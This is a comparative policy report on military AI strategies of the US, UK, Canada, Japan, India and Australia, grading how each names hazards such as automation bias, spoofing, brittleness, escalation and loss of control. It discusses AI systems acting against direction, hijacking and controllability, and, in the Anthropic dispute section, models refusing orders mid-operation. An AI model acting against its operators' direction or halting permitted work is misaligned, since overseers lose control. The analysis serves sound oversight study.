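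Afina told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The summit text with the most technical detail attracted the fewest signatures. That does not show that naming more hazards reduces support, because relations between the major powers had also worsened since Seoul, and Afina was speaking of policies rather than hazards. The summit closed without an announcement of a fourth summit.

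According to the US government, the presidents of the two absent powers, the United States and China, have since agreed in Shenzhen that humans must remain involved in major military decisions that use AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 28 November 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the commitment will work, and an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends could satisfy it.

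## US defence AI strategies from 2018 to 2026

The Pentagon had adopted a new AI strategy only a few weeks before the United States declined to sign the 2026 REAIM text. The main concern in that strategy is that American forces will adopt AI too slowly. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy included the same concern, but also a fairly long list of ways AI can fail.

### Accidents, spoofing and brittleness in 2018

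Part of the Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy covers "military ethics and AI safety". In the public summary, the department promises research into systems that have "a lower risk of accidents", resist "hacking and adversarial spoofing" and show "less unexpected behavior". Spoofing therefore counts as "named" and hijacking as "described".

The strategy also uses "brittleness" in a wider sense than usual, warning that new technology changes complex work systems and brings "new forms of brittleness and error". If a maintenance unit let software predict which helicopter parts will fail, for example, its mechanics might stop keeping their own records. The unit would work better than before until the software had to handle a new type of engine. It would then work worse than before, because nobody would remember how to do the job by hand. The strategy also promises to consider "emergent effects"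 that arise when two or more systems interact, which tests of one system at a time will not reveal.

The 2018 text goes further on escalation than Directive 3000.09. It doesn't use the word "escalation", but it supports open research partly "to reduce the chance of misperception, miscalculation, or accidents", which describes how governments can enter a conflict without intending to. Automation bias is only "implied", by the hope that explainable AI will help people "appropriately trust" it.

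The 2018 Department of Defense AI Strategy also warns that not adopting AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people" and weaken its alliances. It calls for staff to learn by "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale".

### The documents of 2022 to 2024

The Department of Defense's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway was a plan for putting its five AI principles into practice. The November 2023 adoption strategy focused instead on speeding up the use of advanced AI so that American forces "maintain decision superiority", according to the department's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*.

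President Joe Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, covered the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces and had a companion governance framework. Its full title, recorded in the AGORA policy database under *National Security Memorandum on AI*, includes fostering the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* assesses the memorandum that later replaced NSM-25. In it, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, recalls that Biden's approach was to send the most advanced models to a civilian standards institute for voluntary testing and to press for shared international norms.

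The grades below for the pathway, the adoption strategy and the 2024 memorandum are based on their principles, titles and official descriptions. These grades are minimums, because a document may name hazards that its description leaves out.

| Document | Hazards or safeguards | Grade | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 strategy | Accidents, hacking, spoofing, brittleness, miscalculation | Spoofing and brittleness: named. Escalation and hijacking: described | Later strategies have taken its place |
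| 2022 pathway | Those behind the five principles | Brittleness, goal misspecification and a system acting against direction: at least implied | No known revocation, but open to revision |
| 2023 adoption strategy | Slow adoption | No failure mode in the announcement | Still in use |
| 2024 memorandum and framework | Tests of advanced models; safety and trustworthiness | Brittleness: at least implied | President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" |

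The Pentagon's website files the announcement of the 2023 adoption strategy as historical material, but the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued in 2026, cites the adoption strategy as one source of its own authority. The pathway has weaker standing because the new strategy orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. The phrase "associated guidance" very probably includes the 2024 framework.

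### The memo of 9 January 2026

Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on 9 January 2026. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In it, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race and launches seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of these, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, will give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

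Nearly all the orders in the memo are meant to prevent delay. The Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how fast projects deploy AI and arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. A six-week test would miss that deadline. If a supplier issued a new model every two months, testers would have to repeat their work six times a year or rely on results from an older version.

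A second danger is internal "blockers". The memo orders officials to eliminate blockers to data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation". The words "and other policies that inhibit" suggest that testing and certification are themselves among the obstacles, though a generous reader could take the order to mean removing whatever delays testing, such as a shortage of test ranges. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute.

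The memo also objects to AI models whose ideological "tuning" makes their answers less truthful. This is close to goal misspecification from the buyer's side. A model trained to avoid giving offence may be what its developer wanted, but it gives worse answers to an intelligence analyst who needs bluntness. The Global Commission on REAIM pointed out that flattery can also distort answers, but the memo mentions only ideology.

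The remaining problem it names is suppliers' restrictions on how their models are used. It requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to make its AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

The memo mentions neither spoofing nor automation bias. It uses the verb "escalate" twice, both times to mean referring an internal problem to a more senior official. Yet one of its seven projects, Project Grant, aims to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", which an opponent might well misread. A classified annex covers further initiatives and may discuss hazards that the public text omits.

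### Two readings of "imperfect alignment"

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth says the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system does and what its developers or users intend, but officials also use it for agreement between offices. Hegseth could therefore be telling staff to accept the risk that the Pentagon's AI will pursue the wrong ends, or to stop waiting until everybody agrees.

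Hegseth repeated the line three days later in a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas. In the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, it comes just after a complaint about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Elsewhere in the speech he said he wanted the services to "align around clear innovative outcomes" and described an office as "aligned under" the chief technology officer. The memo's two other uses of the verb "align" are also about policies fitting together. Hegseth uses other words, such as "robust" and "objectively truthful", to describe how models behave.

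The technical reading also has some support. The memo is about AI, and many of its readers buy or test models. The complaint about tuning shows that its drafters knew how developers shape a model's behaviour. Disagreement between offices mostly causes delay or duplicated work, which would be a little strange to weigh against losing an arms race.

The bureaucratic reading of the January sentence seems more likely, because the heading and the surrounding sentences are all about pace. Later official statements do not settle which reading is right. In June the White House required military AI to be "steerable", which is close to what researchers mean by "aligned", but it did not use the researchers' word or explain the January sentence. This report grades the phrase as "implied" at most, because it specifies no mechanism.

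Whether Hegseth meant alignment in the technical sense matters more for the grade than in practice. Committees, testers and certifiers are the most likely to notice a badly chosen objective before a system reaches the field. If the department stops waiting for them to agree, it will field more systems that are misaligned in the technical sense.

### The case for speed, and the objections

The department argues that caution harms troops. Hegseth said in Texas that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran an arms race. He complained that traditional contractors deliver systems years late at ten times the proper price, and argued that a department that refuses to accept failure never learns. The memo would replace long approvals with field trials in which operators report problems "within days not years". It also describes commercial models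 as becoming "smarter and more robust every day".

That last claim supports an argument about safety as well as speed. If each new model makes fewer mistakes, spending a year on certification leaves soldiers using a worse model during that year. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which the team defending the national strategy argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. Both teams accepted the need for speed but disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would protect the country or lead to escalation.

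Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that success under the memo is measured by the rate of adoption, "not by reliability or performance". This is slightly unfair, because the memo also calls for measures of "mission impact". But it does not call for a count of errors or accidents, and usage figures would count an officer who copies a wrong answer the same as one who checks it.

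The department was to have benchmarks for "model objectivity", its test for ideological tuning, within 90 days. R Street's *Tech leader* includes the objection that objectivity is hard to define when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. A benchmark can check a model's estimate of a missile's range, but it cannot check at the time whether a naval exercise is cover for an attack, and unintended escalation may depend on that judgement.

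The memo also applies the same ranking of risks to every use of AI. Accepting more error for speed is reasonable for software that drafts travel forms, where a clerk can correct the result, but much harder to defend for an agent that helps choose targets. The memo doesn't estimate either kind of risk, and its only support for the claim that one outweighs the other is the analogy with a race.

Defenders of the memo can reply that it did not repeal the existing rules. Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI employed "securely and within the laws" that govern the department. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, and Directive 3000.09 still requires tests and senior review for autonomous weapons. Congress has also added duties. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University's INSS, notes that both armed services committees'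 versions of the fiscal 2026 defence act called for AI governance frameworks and for teams to oversee and assess models.

The reply is valid but limited, because the directive protects less than it seems to. It applies only to weapon systems, so it excludes GenAI.mil and probably much of Agent Network. It is also departmental policy, not statute. The memo does not specify whether the board could waive parts of the directive, whose waiver procedure gives that power to the deputy secretary. The 2020 principles are even more vulnerable. Hegseth announced in Texas that the days of "equitable AI" were gone. He was attacking diversity policies, but "equitable" is also one of the five principles, where it refers to avoiding unintended bias in AI.

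### Usage limits and the dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Nguyen, Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

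In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Common Dreams reported that Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, questioned whether analysis or politics was behind the action against the company. Other suppliers reached terms with the Pentagon, which announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its June memorandum.

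The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to press reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, responded that the company was still a supply-chain risk.

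On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic said it disagreed and might ask the full court to review the decision.

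The judge's phrase adds a hazard that the older strategies do not list. A model that refuses an order during an operation is, in one sense, out of its operators' control, but it may be doing what its maker designed it to do. Whether this is a fault or a safeguard depends on whose instructions should prevail. The legal dispute also conflates two kinds of limit. A contract clause does not itself stop a model from working, although the supplier might withdraw its service if the customer broke the clause. A refusal trained into the model can stop work at once, and may do so by mistake, for instance when a medic's question about nerve agents looks like a request for a weapon. Testing can show how often trained refusals occur, but it cannot settle the dispute over contractual limits, which is about who has authority.

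### The White House memorandum of June 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

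This rule treats the supplier as a possible hijacker, alongside foreign hackers. It is sensible for a commander who relies on the software in combat. The drawback is that a supplier that is first to discover a dangerous flaw must wait for official approval before it can disable the faulty model.

In other respects, the June text restores some of what the January memo left out. It orders agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Robustness means maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which a brittle system cannot do. This requirement goes further than the "reliable" principle of 2020, under which the Pentagon tests AI within its defined uses.

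Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives people give it. This helps when a system deviates from its instructions, but not when the instructions themselves are bad. For example, a more steerable Patriot would still have shot down the British Tornado. Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", would help only if the crew had time to act.

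| Failure mode | 2018 strategy | January 2026 memo | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied: "appropriately trust" | Absent | Implied: training on AI's limitations |
| Spoofing and other manipulation | Named | Absent | Described: "adversarial attacks" |
| Brittleness | Named | Implied: field trials and feedback | Described: performance outside intended conditions |
| Escalation | Described: "miscalculation" | Absent | Absent |
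| Loss of control: hijacking | Described: "hacking" | Implied: "secure" agents and data centres | Described: outsiders who disable or modify AI |
| Loss of control: no time to intervene | Implied: human judgment | Absent | Implied: "corrective action" |
| Loss of control: system acts against direction | Implied: "unexpected behavior" | Implied at most: "imperfect alignment" | Implied: steerability, controllability |
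| Goal misspecification | Implied: validation | Implied at most: "tuning", "imperfect alignment" | Implied: validation |

Observers differ on how much the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that it shifts from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 reissue of Directive 3000.09, finds "more continuity than change" in the policy itself but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out.

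The grades support Horowitz on the wording, except that neither 2026 text mentions miscalculation, which the 2018 strategy aimed to prevent. The wording does not show how agencies will carry out the June memorandum, which ordered standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk within 120 days, by early October. The testing methods would show how seriously agencies take robustness, but the memorandum allows the methods to be classified, so outsiders may never see them.

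### A command for autonomous warfare, and Congress

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the spread of drones and robots through the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

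Vincent quotes the approved mission from the memo of 30 November. The command is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. The mission addresses the danger of running out of money or weapons in a long war. It doesn't mention any failure of the machines themselves, though large numbers make some failures worse, because a software flaw shared by ten thousand cheap drones affects them all on the same day.

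Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, and Congress could write AI hazards into law at the same time. Nguyen wants Congress to enact the revised weapons rules, once they exist, and to fund independent evaluation. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* similarly argues for adding guardrails to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. An article summarised in Lawfare's *Latest in Executive Branch* calls the alternative to legislation, "regulation by contract", flexible but "profoundly inadequate".

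By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The bill was not yet law in early December. If Congress does not provide the legislation that Project Agincourt's leaders want, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to their memo.

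## The UK's strategy, policy statement and safety rules

A ministry's rules for its own staff may include hazards that its public strategy omits. The United Kingdom has published both kinds of text, so the two can be compared. In June 2022, the Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) and a companion policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Its rules for staff are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

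The test is imperfect because the published JSP 936 is incomplete. The Ministry of Defence had issued it to staff by May 2024, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and the version released that November replaces references to other internal policies with a placeholder. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion aid made with the government's defence laboratory. The published half still gives a fairly clear answer, as it contains much more on brittleness and over-reliance than the strategy or the policy statement, but nothing on escalation, which the strategy covers at some length.

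### Escalation and existential risk in the strategy

In the strategy, the Ministry of Defence expects a growing number of AI-enabled forces that operate faster and are hard to tell from conventional ones. It expects some to "display unexpected behaviours", and an observer may not know whether a commander intended the behaviour, a hacker caused it or it resulted from several systems interacting badly. With fewer people involved, the result could be "spirals of violence and escalation". In a later passage on nuclear deterrence, the ministry also warns of "machine-speed escalation", but says that better modelling and better-informed decisions could make war by miscalculation less likely. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor NATO's strategies contain anything comparable.

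The proposed remedies are codes of conduct, other confidence-building measures and talks with potential adversaries. The Ministry also promises that irresponsible use of AI will be "discovered, attributed, and met with an appropriate response", which could work against these measures. If a foreign drone with a navigation fault crossed a border and fired, and the UK mistook this for recklessness and retaliated, an accident would become a conflict. The warning about behaviour with hidden causes is a good reason to attribute slowly, but the document does not connect the two passages.

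In the strategy, the UK also promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". This promise is narrower than the nuclear clause in the 2024 REAIM text, which also covers the actions that inform a nuclear decision.

The strategy twice commits the Ministry to "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise", in the executive summary and in the chapter on future security policy. Neither passage defines these risks or suggests a cause. The second appears among paragraphs about deepfakes, shortages of computer chips and disinformation that could paralyse national decision-making, so "existential" could just as easily refer to the survival of the British state as to machines escaping human control. The phrase is too vague to count towards any of the six failure modes.

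Some people close to the drafting did have the AI-safety meaning in mind. The strategy lists Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk among the country's sources of expertise, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, commented on parts of earlier drafts. A week after publication, the think tank recommended an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence. The Ministry's existing ethics panel was not a substitute, since it had no decision-making powers and by June 2022 had played no part in policy on AI safety or lethal autonomous weapons. The nearest thing to a follow-up in JSP 936 is an order to halt development or deployment where "catastrophic risks are present", again without a definition.

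### Unpredictability and speed in the policy statement

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* lists six challenges: algorithmic bias, accountability, unpredictability, unintended consequences and incentives, effects on the workforce, and human control. Under unpredictability, the Ministry of Defence warns that systems may misbehave "particularly in new or complex environments", which describes brittleness. The challenge of unintended consequences and incentives concerns side-effects on people. If software ranked intelligence units by how many reports they filed, for instance, analysts would file more and shorter reports. The badly chosen measure would distort their behaviour, much as a badly chosen objective distorts a machine's.

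The policy statement treats slow human reactions mainly as a reason to give machines more freedom. A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire "faster than a human could react", and the Ministry argues that real-time supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint". People would exercise control beforehand, by setting the system's operating parameters. This is hard to dispute for missile defence at sea, but it relies heavily on well-chosen parameters, and the Patriot's were too broad when it shot down a British Tornado in 2003. None of the three British documents mentions that loss, although the Ministry's own inquiry had analysed it in detail.

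| Failure mode | Strategy, 2022 | Policy statement, 2022 | JSP 936, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied: training and licences for operators | Implied: training on limits and "fail states" | Described: outputs that "mislead human operators" |
| Spoofing and other manipulation | Named, as "poisoning" of data | Implied: "secure" systems | Named, as data poisoning |
| Brittleness | Implied: testing throughout a system's life | Described: unpredictability in new environments | Described: worse performance outside design conditions |
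| Escalation | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control: hijacking | Described: interference with "communications and commands" | Implied: "secure" systems | Described: adversaries who "interfere with the AI performance" |
| Loss of control: no time to intervene | Described: technologies that "compress decision times" | Described: weapons faster than human reactions | Described: autonomy that leaves less room for human decisions |
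| Loss of control: system acts against direction | Implied: "unexpected behaviours" | Implied: human control throughout a system's life | Implied: limits on behaviour, withdrawal from use |
| Goal misspecification | Implied: validation | Implied: checks that systems "work as intended" | Implied: "intent" of requirements, validation |

### What JSP 936 adds

JSP 936 is most thorough on brittleness. It relies on the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed a system. The Ministry of Defence states that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside this domain or free of errors inside it. Staff must test a system at the edges of its domain, show that it behaves safely beyond them, and monitor its surroundings once it is in service. If they buy a civilian product, they must also identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions its makers designed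 it for and those of war. The British rules go further than the American and NATO principles, which call for tests within defined uses.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham secured access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs in August 2026 so that Britain can train military AI on battlefield data. A program trained on drone video of Ukrainian farmland, for example, would need fresh evidence before British troops used it in the Arctic. Staff must also assure and record the origin of all data from the moment it is collected. That will be difficult when another country's army gathered the data under fire and the enemy had good reason to put out decoys.

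JSP 936 names data poisoning and describes spoofing, two attacks an adversary could make. In spoofing, AI gives a wrong output "due to a misleading input". Staff must analyse both and report any remaining known weakness to the person who owns the risk.

The Ministry describes automation bias without using the term, which the US-led Political Declaration had used a year earlier. It warns that plausible but false answers from language models may lead operators into poor decisions, and it wants training that helps users "calibrate their trust", which covers both too much trust and too little. Where AI gives an operator advice, staff should identify other sources of information so that they can see how far the AI is influencing the decision. An expert should make additional checks on risky decisions. These remedies are more practical than the Declaration's general call for training.

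JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. Its rules on boundary testing and data poisoning use "must", while those on trust, alternative sources and expert checks all use the weaker "should". A team short of time could consider a second source of information, decide against it and still comply.

The UK documents give goal misspecification closer attention than the US directive or NATO's strategies do. When a system learns its behaviour from data, staff must demonstrate that the training method and data meet "the intent" of the original requirement, and they should justify the performance measure they optimise. For example, a mine-hunting program might be tested on 1,000 sonar images, ten of which show a mine. If it answers "no mine" every time, it is 99 per cent accurate but finds no mines. An engineer who had to justify accuracy as the measure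 would probably notice this problem.

However, the rule on intent applies only to learned behaviour. Hand-written criteria like the Patriot's fall under the ordinary software rule, which requires engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement but doesn't test whether the requirement is right. The remaining safeguard against a bad requirement is validation, which the Ministry sums up as "did we build the right thing". JSP 936 prescribes these safeguards but never describes a system that does harm by meeting its objective, so the grade is "implied".

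One provision of JSP 936 could perhaps extend to escalation. Risk analyses should include the "reasonably predictable behaviours" of whatever the AI interacts with, in hostile as well as benign surroundings, and a thoughtful engineer might include an enemy commander's reaction. But the provision is about the safety of the system, and nothing in JSP 936 directs staff to consider a wider conflict. The most likely reason is that it is written for project teams, who assess one system at a time, whereas escalation happens between governments. The Ministry may deal with escalation in operational planning. Still, the engineers who program a drone's evasive manoeuvres are well placed to make them less alarming to the other side.

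### From hazard to signature

JSP 936 sets out duties for dealing with a hazard at different stages of a system's life. The table shows these duties for brittleness. The Ministry lets each organisation assign many of the roles, so some entries in the last column give the most likely holder.

| Stage | Duty | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Outset, and after any material change | Assess the ethical risk | Project team; senior leaders review the result |
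| Requirements | Define the operating conditions and analyse hazards that the AI introduces | Project team |
| Testing | Show performance at the edges of those conditions and safe behaviour beyond them | Project team and a separate verification team |
| Handover to another organisation | Understand and accept the risk | The receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer |
| Use | Monitor surroundings and performance; withdraw a system that exceeds acceptable bounds | Operating organisation |
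| Every year | Submit a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by auditable evidence | Executive board, to the Second Permanent Secretary |

A project's risk rating determines who must approve it. Projects with a critical or severe risk need approval from the Second Permanent Secretary (a senior civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. Those with a major risk need approval from a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. For moderate and minor risks, the army, navy or other organisation concerned can approve its own project.

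The weak point is that staff rate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if all the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". For example, a targeting aid whose errors could kill civilians might have one safeguard, an officer who checks every recommendation. Assuming the check works, staff may rate the risk as moderate, and the army then approves the project itself. But if the officer has come to approve everything, the true risk is severe and nobody senior has seen it. Automation bias is especially hard for this procedure to handle because it disables the safeguard on which the rating depends. JSP 936 singles out AI that applies force for special attention, but referral to the Ministry's central AI policy unit still depends on the level of risk.

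The rules also leave some room for delay. The cover note describes them as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Seventeen defence organisations, including the Royal Navy and the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises their first assurance statements and describes the effort as being at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority reported not yet using AI. The body that buys the forces' equipment wrote that the challenge of acquiring and assuring AI responsibly "should not be understated".

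The Ministry of Defence nevertheless concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. That may be true, but the conclusion rests on the organisations' statements about themselves, and the senior officers neither test nor certify systems. A year earlier, these officers were still working out how to find resources for the job, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024).

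The Ministry already faces the question of over-reliance in its own offices. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a freedom of information request showed the Ministry keeps no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. This does not clearly breach JSP 936, which excludes common office tools where the risk is low and makes users responsible for checking the output. But without central records, it will be hard to know how often those checks fail. The Ministry did disclose that AI had helped to produce the cover page and foreword of JSP 936.

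Official and outside accounts suggest that newer policy documents put more weight on adoption. *Laying the Groundwork* presents the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 as a commitment to "world-leading innovation in autonomous systems" and a call for the skills to use AI responsibly. That account names no failure mode, but it is too brief to justify grading the Review "absent". The same caution applies to the Defence Investment Plan of 2026. Cole and Wilkinson report that the plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. This figure indicates how much British forces will depend on these systems, but not which hazards the planners considered.

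Lords and Commons committees have examined military AI, the Lords focusing on weapon systems and the Commons on the Ministry's capacity and expertise. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* warns that adversaries might use AI in a "malign, unsafe and unethical" way, which mostly concerns deliberate misuse. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), cites a UN resolution, REAIM and NATO, and promises work on "practical risk-reduction measures" but doesn't name any risks.

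Outside critics Cole and Wilkinson, who point to civilian deaths in recent wars, call for guardrails such as mandatory testing and transparency about how the government carries out its policies. JSP 936 already makes much testing mandatory, at least on paper. Their demand for transparency is stronger, because outsiders cannot see the risk ratings, the assurance evidence or the toolkit in Part 2. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, also criticises secrecy and weak safeguards, and raises a concern about reliance on private contractors.

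Dependence on the United States raises a further problem. Cole and Wilkinson describe "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster, the fear that an ally could disable technology British forces rely on. In this case, the hijacker could be a friendly government as well as a supplier. The closest provision in JSP 936 recommends that staff assess whether foreign export controls could restrict Britain's freedom to maintain, modify and operate its AI. Staff might then find that Washington could refuse a licence, but they could easily miss that a system's maker can switch it off from abroad.

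## Strategies of Canada, Australia, Japan and India

In their 2024 strategy, Canadian defence officials also describe reliance on outside partners for AI as a weakness. Australia, Japan and India have published texts on military AI too. The four countries' texts differ widely in which hazards they name and how binding they are.

### How far each text binds anyone

In *The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), Canada's defence department promised to be "AI-enabled" by 2030. The strategy's one firm rule on weapons was that applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". Most of the other safeguards had not yet been written. The department left a planned AI centre to write ethics principles and a risk framework, and a later directive to set responsibilities and deadlines. It also warned that some military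 uses might fall outside the Canadian government's general AI policy, and that senior branches would then have to write their own guidance. *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* (Salt, 2025) still cited this strategy when describing how the Canadian forces were responding to AI.

The Australian text, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021), summarises a single workshop and, according to its cover page, "does not represent an official position of Defence". Australia's Department of Defence (2021) called the report's suggestions a starting point. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) later applied the method to a command and control system that was still a concept. Grades for the 2021 report therefore measure what a group of experts and stakeholders thought worth raising, not government policy at the time or since.

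Japan has two official texts. The Ministry of Defense's *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024) is a basic policy on promoting the use of AI. The minister presented it as the ministry's first, according to the provisional English translation of *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024* (2024). *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* is a guideline on the responsible use of AI in equipment research and development. The ministry's overview, *責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* (2025), dates it to June 2025. The guideline has more practical force because project teams are meant to comply with it and a failed review ends a project. The ministry plans to update it, so the grades below apply to the first version.

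India's Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework helps developers and evaluators assess AI systems and comes with guidelines on specific measures, according to the country's defence research organisation (DRDO, 2024). Yet *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) finds that Indian defence AI "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms" and depends on internal practice. India was still referring to the framework in October 2026, when a member of parliament cited it at the United Nations (Prokerala, *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*).

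### Limits of the technology

Japan's Ministry of Defense explains most clearly why AI fails when conditions change. Its basic policy names *domein shifuto* (domain shift), in which the data a system processes in use differs from its training data, making its answers less accurate. The ministry adds that AI's answers are limited in any unprecedented situation.

It also concludes that buying better hardware and software is not enough. The forces need staff and data systems to collect new examples while the system is in use, analyse them, retrain the model and send the new version back to units. This cycle is a good remedy for brittleness, but retraining can degrade safety features. Japan's 2025 guideline repeats the warning about this risk from the US-led Political Declaration, which Japan endorsed.

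The basic policy formally lists only three risks: errors that make AI unreliable, bias from skewed training data, and misuse. It mentions domain shift in the background section instead. *ＡＩ導入推進*, a fiscal 2025 budget document from Japan's Ministry of Defense, also mentions errors and bias but not changed conditions.

Canada's Department of National Defence compares human and artificial intelligence in a table of strengths and weaknesses. It writes that AI cannot "understand the implications of decisions" or take account of facts outside its training data. Elsewhere it warns that predictions based on the past may miss "low-probability but high-impact events", which describes brittleness. The table's claim that AI cannot "learn across problems" was already doubtful for large language models in 2024. The department also left general AI out of the strategy, about two years before the A Coruña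 summit text called on governments to anticipate it.

Canada's strategy addresses these limits by requiring people to always analyse AI's outputs "against expert human judgement". In one of its case studies, defence researchers trained neural networks on three years of sensor data from ships' engines, generators, propeller shafts and gearboxes. The program predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time, but it also raised false alarms. An engineer following the strategy would inspect the machinery after an alarm, but would not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the machinery was sound, because the program gave no such warning for about a quarter of the repairs.

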